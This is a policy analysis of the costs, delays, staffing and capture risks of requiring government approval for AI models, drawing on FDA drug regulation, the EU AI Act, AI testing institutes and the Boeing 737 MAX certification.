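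The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between 1960–61 and 1966–70, and about threefold in Britain. The British decline suggests that much of the American decline would have happened anyway. After further adjustments, Grabowski and his co-authors estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Meanwhile, the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months to 27.

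This comparison is much better evidence than a forecast for one country, though the British data cover only two years before the American law. It shows that the law made new drugs more expensive to develop. It can't show whether patients were worse off, because it doesn't measure how good the missing drugs would have been.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and reviewed the medical evidence on most of those that only one country had. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. FDA officials told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were missing nothing important, but the following year the head of the agency's drugs bureau withdrew such statements. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical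 official could block them.

Heart drugs are still the critics' favourite example. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that delays to beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure, caused thousands of deaths a year. But at the hearing, Peltzman named two beta blockers as available only in Britain, and one of them, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later. American caution about heart drugs probably caused more deaths than it prevented, though it did protect Americans from practolol.

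### Faster reviews and safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines for reviewing drugs. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 12.9 months over the next two decades. In the 1980s, only 2–3% of new drugs reached American patients before patients in other countries, compared with 60% in 1998.

The fees paid for more reviewers, so they very likely explain part of the change. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much, because Congress was also relaxing the requirements. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 74% of drugs approved after mid-2012 had used at least one special route or designation, up from 49% before the fees. Several of these routes and designations allow weaker or less direct evidence.

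Researchers have argued for years about whether deadlines made reviews less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the analysis of an FDA for AI, reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in his data, and he corrected them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later needed a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change the comparison a lot.

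Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern in a longer set of data. They suggested that hurried reviewers skimp on the last stage, when they settle the label's warnings. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the analysis contained further errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They said the link disappeared once they fixed both problems. Neither side was disinterested; Nardinelli, for example, was an FDA economist.

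*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), a later study, avoids the dispute over the fee law. It examined approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia and found that regulators approve 18.6% of drugs in December, more than twice the share in an average month. Approvals also cluster at the ends of months and before national holidays. Officials apparently rush to finish reviews by these dates, whether or not a law sets a deadline. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of serious side effects, even among drugs for the same kind of disease.

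Slower reviews would not necessarily be better. Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who lived because a drug arrived sooner. If regulators are usually too strict, rushing may even do some good. Still, there is little reason for reviews to be most lenient in December, and the researchers suggest spreading approvals through the year or reviewing some drugs again after a busy month.

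Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 later needed a new warning or other safety action, and two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether slower approval would have caught those problems.

### Too strict for one disease and too lenient for another

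The right amount of caution depends on what happens to people while they wait. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the right level for particular diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Lowering that figure keeps out more useless drugs but also more good ones. The researchers used estimates of how much harm each disease does to look for the figure that would minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes.

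For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was 24–28%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which often grows slowly and has existing treatments, it was 1.2–1.5%. By these figures, the FDA's usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The results come from a model rather than from observing patients, and they depend on the values put into it, such as how bad the side effects of a useless drug are. Still, they are a good argument against a single standard for AI systems as different as a hiring tool and a frontier model.

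People who can't get an approved product may also use something worse. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that estimates of the FDA's effects are incomplete if they ignore patients who turn to unproven treatments outside its control while they wait. He found that accelerating the approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits for health and the economy. Similarly, a hospital that can't buy a new AI model might keep using an older one or download a foreign one.

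### What the EU's rules might cost

The best-known cost estimates for AI concern the EU's AI Act, under which most makers will assess themselves, so the estimates don't measure the cost of outside approval. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated the costs for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would cost the maker €6,000–7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000–7,500. The customer would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

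A study for the Commission by outside researchers, led by Andrea Renda, gave higher figures. A company that wasn't already doing any of the required work would pay about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the development cost. If it also had no quality management system, it would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021). It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small company with €10 million in revenue and one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit.

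*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021), written by some of the researchers behind the Commission's study, argues that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be around a tenth of the total, and only to companies starting from nothing. If a tenth of systems cost 17% more, the average increase across all AI is 1.7%. This is a strong reply to the €31 billion figure but a weaker one to the small-company example. The €400,000 in that example is close to the study's own upper estimate for a quality system and one year's upkeep, and a start-up may not already have such a system.

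All of these are forecasts made before the law's final text existed, and the duties for hiring tools still haven't begun. Newer estimates are not much firmer. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used several language models to estimate how much work New York's RAISE bill would create for a big developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $150 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $420,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. However, RAISE is a disclosure law and doesn't delay a release.

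### A month's review and two months between models

For frontier models, the delay is likely to cost more than the paperwork. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that a typical drug takes 10–15 years to develop, whereas an AI model is often released and replaced within 10–15 months. The gap between releases is even shorter. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. If a review took as long as the FDA's median of 9.9 months, a model would be several versions out of date when it went on sale.

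The periods governments have used for AI are much shorter. The White House framework allows up to 30 days. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and the export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks.

A fixed delay does not necessarily slow progress. If every model arrives 30 days late, users are always a month behind, but they still get new models as often as before. Progress slows if the reviewer has a queue, or if the developer needs income or feedback from one model before it can finish the next. Reviewers can also work while the developer runs its own final tests, so a 30-day review may add only a week or two.

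Minor updates are harder to fit into an approval process. The R Street Institute warned that companies update AI systems weekly or daily, and that many formal audits would be out of date before they were finished. An approver could keep up only by exempting small changes or agreeing to them in advance, as the FDA does for some device software.

### When is the delay worth it?

Approval is worth having if the harm it prevents is larger than everything it costs:

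*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V* + *C*

On the left, *p* is the chance that a model has a serious defect, *q* is the share of such defects that the review catches, and *H* is the harm a defect would do. On the right, *d* is the number of months of delay and *B* is the benefit people lose each month. In the next term, *r* is how often the approver wrongly refuses a sound model and *V* is the value lost when that happens. *C* is the cost of the review.

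Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of a defect that would do $50 billion of harm, and that a review catches half of such defects. The review then prevents an expected $500 million of harm. It also delays the model by one month, which costs users $300 million, and wrongly refuses 5% of sound models, each worth $2 billion, for an expected loss of $98 million. The review itself costs $20 million. The total cost is $418 million, which is $82 million less than the harm prevented, so approval is narrowly worth it.

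| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500m | $418m | Yes |
| The review catches 40% of defects | $400m | $418m | No |
| The chance of a defect is 1% | $250m | $419m | No |
| The delay is two months | $500m | $718m | No |
| The delay is nine days | $500m | $208m | Yes |
| A defect would do $100 billion of harm | $1,000m | $418m | Yes |

The review in the original example has to catch about 42% of serious defects to break even. Nobody knows whether today's tests for catastrophic risks can do that, and *p* and *H* are guesses too. Governments have much more control over the delay. If they cut it from a month to nine days, approval would be worthwhile even if the review caught only 21% of defects. They can promise a shorter delay more easily than a test that works twice as well. With a delay of 9.9 months, a defect would have to do more than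 $300 billion of harm to justify the wait.

The formula leaves out two things that could change the answer. If a similar model is already on sale, *B* and *H* should count only what the new one adds, and both may be small. And if a developer fixes a defect before applying because it expects a review, the approval requirement caused the fix even though the reviewer never finds the defect. Carpenter and Ezell give this second effect as their main reason for approval, and it may be larger than anything in the formula.

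Review is even harder to justify for the hiring tool. If 5% of tools discriminate, the review catches 90% of those, and each discriminatory tool does $1 million of damage, the average review prevents $45,000 of harm. A $100,000 review isn't worth it even with no delay, but a standard test costing $10,000 might be.

### Whether approval favours large companies

A fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. The R Street Institute adds that established companies that help write the rules can gain from raising their rivals' costs. This is a reason to be suspicious when a leading AI developer asks for regulation, though it doesn't show that the developer is wrong about the danger.

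Evidence from the drug industry supports the worry that approval requirements reduce competition. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that FDA rules had drastically reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. Large companies lost less, and made up for it by selling more as their competitors fell behind. Mulligan found that after Congress revised the rules for generic drugs in 2017, lowering barriers to entry, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

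Compliance rules can favor large companies even when they don't require approval. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and tracking tools. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated because websites tended to drop the smaller ones. An AI law that relied on self-assessment could therefore also help the biggest companies.

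Frontier AI differs from these markets because it is already expensive to enter. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford a $20 million review, so requiring approval only for such models would not shut out many start-ups. Approval would be more likely to shut out companies that adapt somebody else's model and makers of tools like the hiring software, where a small team can build a good product for €170,000.

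The simplest remedy lawmakers have tried is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. This works well if small companies can do only a little harm, which is roughly true of hiring tools but not of frontier models, since a start-up's model could be as good at designing a virus as a large company's. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer to the public but harder to administer.

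Governments can also reduce the fees. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small business's first drug, and it charges small device makers about a quarter of the normal rate, or $7,163 for a 510(k). The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to consider a company's size when setting fees. Waivers reduce only the smallest part of the cost. Small drug companies still have to pay for their trials, which is one reason many license their discoveries to larger firms.

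Sandboxes go further, letting a company test a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator supervises and advises. The AI Act requires member states to provide them. The best evidence comes from British finance, where *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering one. The regulator chose the companies, so some might have attracted investors anyway. A sandbox suits the hiring tool better than a frontier model. A regulator can limit the tool's trial to three employers, but it can't be sure of containing a model that is good at breaking into computers.

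Deadlines may matter most to small companies. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month and has nothing else to sell loses $3 million if it waits six months for an answer, about 100 times the full fee for a 510(k). But the drug studies suggest that a hard deadline can lead officials to approve too quickly. Lawmakers could allow a limited extension, as Khan suggested for OpenAI's plan, and require a second review of any system approved in the last few days before the deadline.

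## Whether regulators have the staff, skill and independence

A regulator with too few staff can meet its deadlines only by checking less. The governments that might require approval for frontier models already have offices that test or supervise these models, so we can estimate how much more those offices would need.

### The offices that exist now

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, received $10 million from Congress in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A loan from a federal technology fund raises its total for the year to about $15 million, according to IFP, a US think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The US administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most documents use the older name.

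| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | £66 million a year | About €46 million to set it up |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Tests | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 | It could enforce the frontier rules only from August 2026 |
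| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes |

The staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and CAISI's count of evaluations comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The test figures measure slightly different things, because one model can go through several evaluations. Much of the EU AI Office's staff works on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so far fewer than 125 of them can test a frontier model.

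How long a test takes depends on what it is meant to find out. British testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new OpenAI chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They published their findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it. CAISI completed its extra tests of GPT-5.6 during a 13-day limited launch. Testing would take longer if it had to support a decision that a developer could challenge in court, which none of these tests did.

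### How many reviews a compulsory system would need

About five companies develop frontier models in the United States. If each released a major model every two months, a regulator would have to do 30 reviews a year. If each review took ten people one month, the regulator would need 25 full-time testers. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 25 would cost about $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's appropriation. If every model also had two updates important enough to review, the regulator would need 75 testers and about $26 million a year.

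Regulators need money to develop tests as well as to run them. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI plan assigns to it, with more for developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) than for monitoring models and running the tests ($13.7 million). Tests may also become more expensive. The British institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails at a task with $100 of computing power may succeed with $10,000, and a determined attacker might pay that much.

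Even so, five developers could split an $84 million bill, paying about $17 million each, which is little compared with what they spend on training.

Approving every high-risk system would be a much larger job, and nobody has counted the systems. When the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, classified 106 business systems under the draft AI Act in 2023, it judged 18% to be high-risk and could not decide about another 40%. If the EU had 10,000 high-risk systems and each took one reviewer 30 working days, the first round would occupy about 1,360 people for a year of 220 working days. That is 11 times the AI Office's staff. The reviewers would also need to understand hiring, credit, policing and schools.

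### Europe's shortage of assessors

When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, it tried to spread the work of certifying them among private organizations called notified bodies. The new regulation required these bodies to requalify under stricter standards and required manufacturers to supply more clinical evidence, even for many devices that had been on sale for years. Only about 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and the bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months.

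Thousands of older EU certificates for medical devices were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In 2023 lawmakers moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of notified bodies, which assess the devices, has since risen to about 50. Makers caused some of the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files, but the EU had also set its deadline before it knew whether there would be enough assessors.

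The AI Act makes the same mistake less likely by limiting outside assessment to a few kinds of system. At the start of 2026, however, member states had authorised few if any notified bodies for it, and the EU had not yet listed any harmonised standards, the official standards that makers can follow to show they meet the high-risk requirements. The most advanced draft, on quality management, had gone out for public comment only in October 2025. As the Act stands, medical software that uses AI will go to the same notified bodies as other medical devices. The Act's requirements for this software begin in August 2028, five months before the last extended deadline for older devices, so the bodies may have to assess both groups at once.

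### What more money would buy

Politicians from both American parties want to give CAISI more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year and that the administration has requested $27 million for 2027. It also reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, an amount he proposed in committee and then withdrew. Britain promised its institute another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

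A government can also fund a regulator by charging applicants. Industry fees pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget and most of its work on medicines. This revenue spares taxpayers and grows with the number of applications, but the agency renegotiates the fees with the drug industry every five years, along with the deadlines it promises to meet. An AI regulator funded by five companies would be more exposed to industry pressure, unless Congress fixed the fees by law.

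Higher pay would help with recruitment. The British institute pays up to £145,000 below the top ranks, and some of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. IFP assumes salaries of about $195,000 for CAISI's technical staff, with special pay scales for senior researchers. No public pay scale will match what the companies offer, so both governments rely on people who come for a "tour of duty" of a few years. The turnover keeps expertise current, but it also means that many testers will soon be looking for work at the companies they test.

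Other agencies can lend experts. Specialists from across government already join CAISI's evaluations, and CAISI needs them for tests of weapons risks because few AI researchers have expertise in areas such as nerve agents. IFP considers staff loans too piecemeal to support even a basic version of CAISI. The lending agency can also recall its people in an emergency, when CAISI may need them too.

More funding could therefore fix the shortage of testers and computing power for frontier models within a few years. It could eventually provide enough assessors of hiring tools too, though training them would take longer. But it would not give regulators tests that have not yet been invented. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield argues that funding CAISI alone is not enough because testers still can't say when they have tested a model enough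 to call it safe. She expects licensed private assessors to attract talent and investment to this problem. These assessors would also start without the tests, but several competing groups may develop them sooner than one office would.

Access to models depends on legal powers, not funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill to see models. Its researchers also do not learn how the companies trained those models. The institute's budget did not help when the Trump administration asked developers to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute.

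### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The cheapest way for a regulator to get skilled staff is to let a manufacturer's own employees do the checking. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that ending this practice, known as delegation, would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. At Boeing, an FAA office of around 45 people supervised about 1,500 employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

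The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to start, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly, and start because of a single faulty sensor.

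The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the transportation department's inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would operate only in rare conditions. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about that result, according to congressional investigators.

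The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, force the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries did the same before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

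Delegation does not fully explain the disaster. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was sound and that more direct FAA involvement would not necessarily have changed the result. FAA engineers might have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, which was common in the industry. But an agency that lacks the expertise or information to recognise a dangerous design also can't tell which parts of it are safe to delegate. After the first crash, the FAA also waited despite an alarming estimate from its own staff.

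In December 2020, Congress continued to let aircraft makers' employees act for the FAA but changed the terms. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each employee who acts for it, and it may not delegate certain findings about new critical features until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Supervisors who interfere with these employees face penalties, but in 2024 an expert panel found that some of the employees still feared retaliation.

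A frontier developer's staff could run routine tests under similar rules, since they know the model best and outsiders could repeat a sample of the tests. The regulator would need to make any judgment about a new or increased ability itself. MCAS was fairly harmless when the FAA first reviewed it. It became dangerous after a later change that the right people never reviewed, and AI models change far more often than aircraft.

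### Capture by industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. This rarely takes bribery, because officials depend on the companies for information, work with them every day and may want jobs there later. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. That doesn't prove they were lenient, because a strict reviewer who knows the rules is valuable to a company too.

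The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, is more troubling. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether the best trial was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved Aduhelm the next June anyway, because the drug removed a brain protein that might be connected to the disease. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and the drug's maker, Biogen, in one year. The two had also jointly written the document that the advisers received. The FDA defended its conduct. Biogen was not the only influence, since patients' groups had also lobbied hard for approval. The company abandoned the drug in 2024.

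An AI regulator would depend on the companies it regulates. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan notes that CAISI would develop its methods with the developers it was supposed to measure, because the government lacks access to models, current techniques and enough skilled people. A body that keeps updating its own rules is also always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Khan's remedy is the normal American procedure of public comment and written reasons for each change. Others want private assessors to choose the tests because that procedure is slow.

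Personal interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, although keeping it might have made him a fortune. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected. A government can forbid its officials to hold such stakes or jobs, but if it excludes everyone who has worked for a frontier developer, it will have few people left who know how to test a model.

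### Pressure from politicians

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason for his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been standing in since then.

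In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish again, and Khanna (2026), a Democrat, demanded an explanation two months later. CAISI still released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute in July. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or withhold the findings to please the industry. Other people told the same reporter that being closer to the president might give the unit more influence and money.

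CAISI already had little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension of Fable 5, but that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had skilled testers but made the decision largely without them, and a bigger budget would not have prevented that.

The Cato Institute fears that politicians would misuse a power to approve AI models. It claims that the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons, but gives no example. One good example is from 2011, when the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

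### Safeguards for the power to approve

The contraceptive case shows why appeals matter and how badly they can work. Campaigners first petitioned the FDA in 2001, 12 years before the judge's order. A frontier developer can't wait even 12 months, since its model may be out of date in two months. Judges or a panel with their own technical advisers would have to decide an appeal against a refusal within weeks.

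A court can review a decision properly only if the regulator has given written reasons and there is a standard to compare them with. The June 2026 executive order gives the public neither. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the order's classified thresholds let the government widen or narrow the scheme without notice. A regulator could keep its test questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests for and what result leads to a refusal.

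Published criteria also help officials resist their own government. In autumn 2020 the White House held up FDA guidelines that would make companies follow Covid vaccine volunteers for about two months before seeking authorisation, a wait that ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election. The FDA published the requirement in a document for its advisers, and the White House then dropped its opposition.

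A fixed term would stop a president from replacing the head of a regulator after four days, if the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct and the courts enforced it. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Limiting a regulator's scope gives protection that depends less on who holds office. A regulator that can refuse a model only for a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, needs evidence of one of them before it can punish a company for its politics. "National security" and "ethics" are too broad to give this protection.

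It also helps to separate the testers' findings from the final decision and publish both. Outsiders could judge the Aduhelm approval because the FDA had released the advisers' votes and a critical review by one of its own statisticians.
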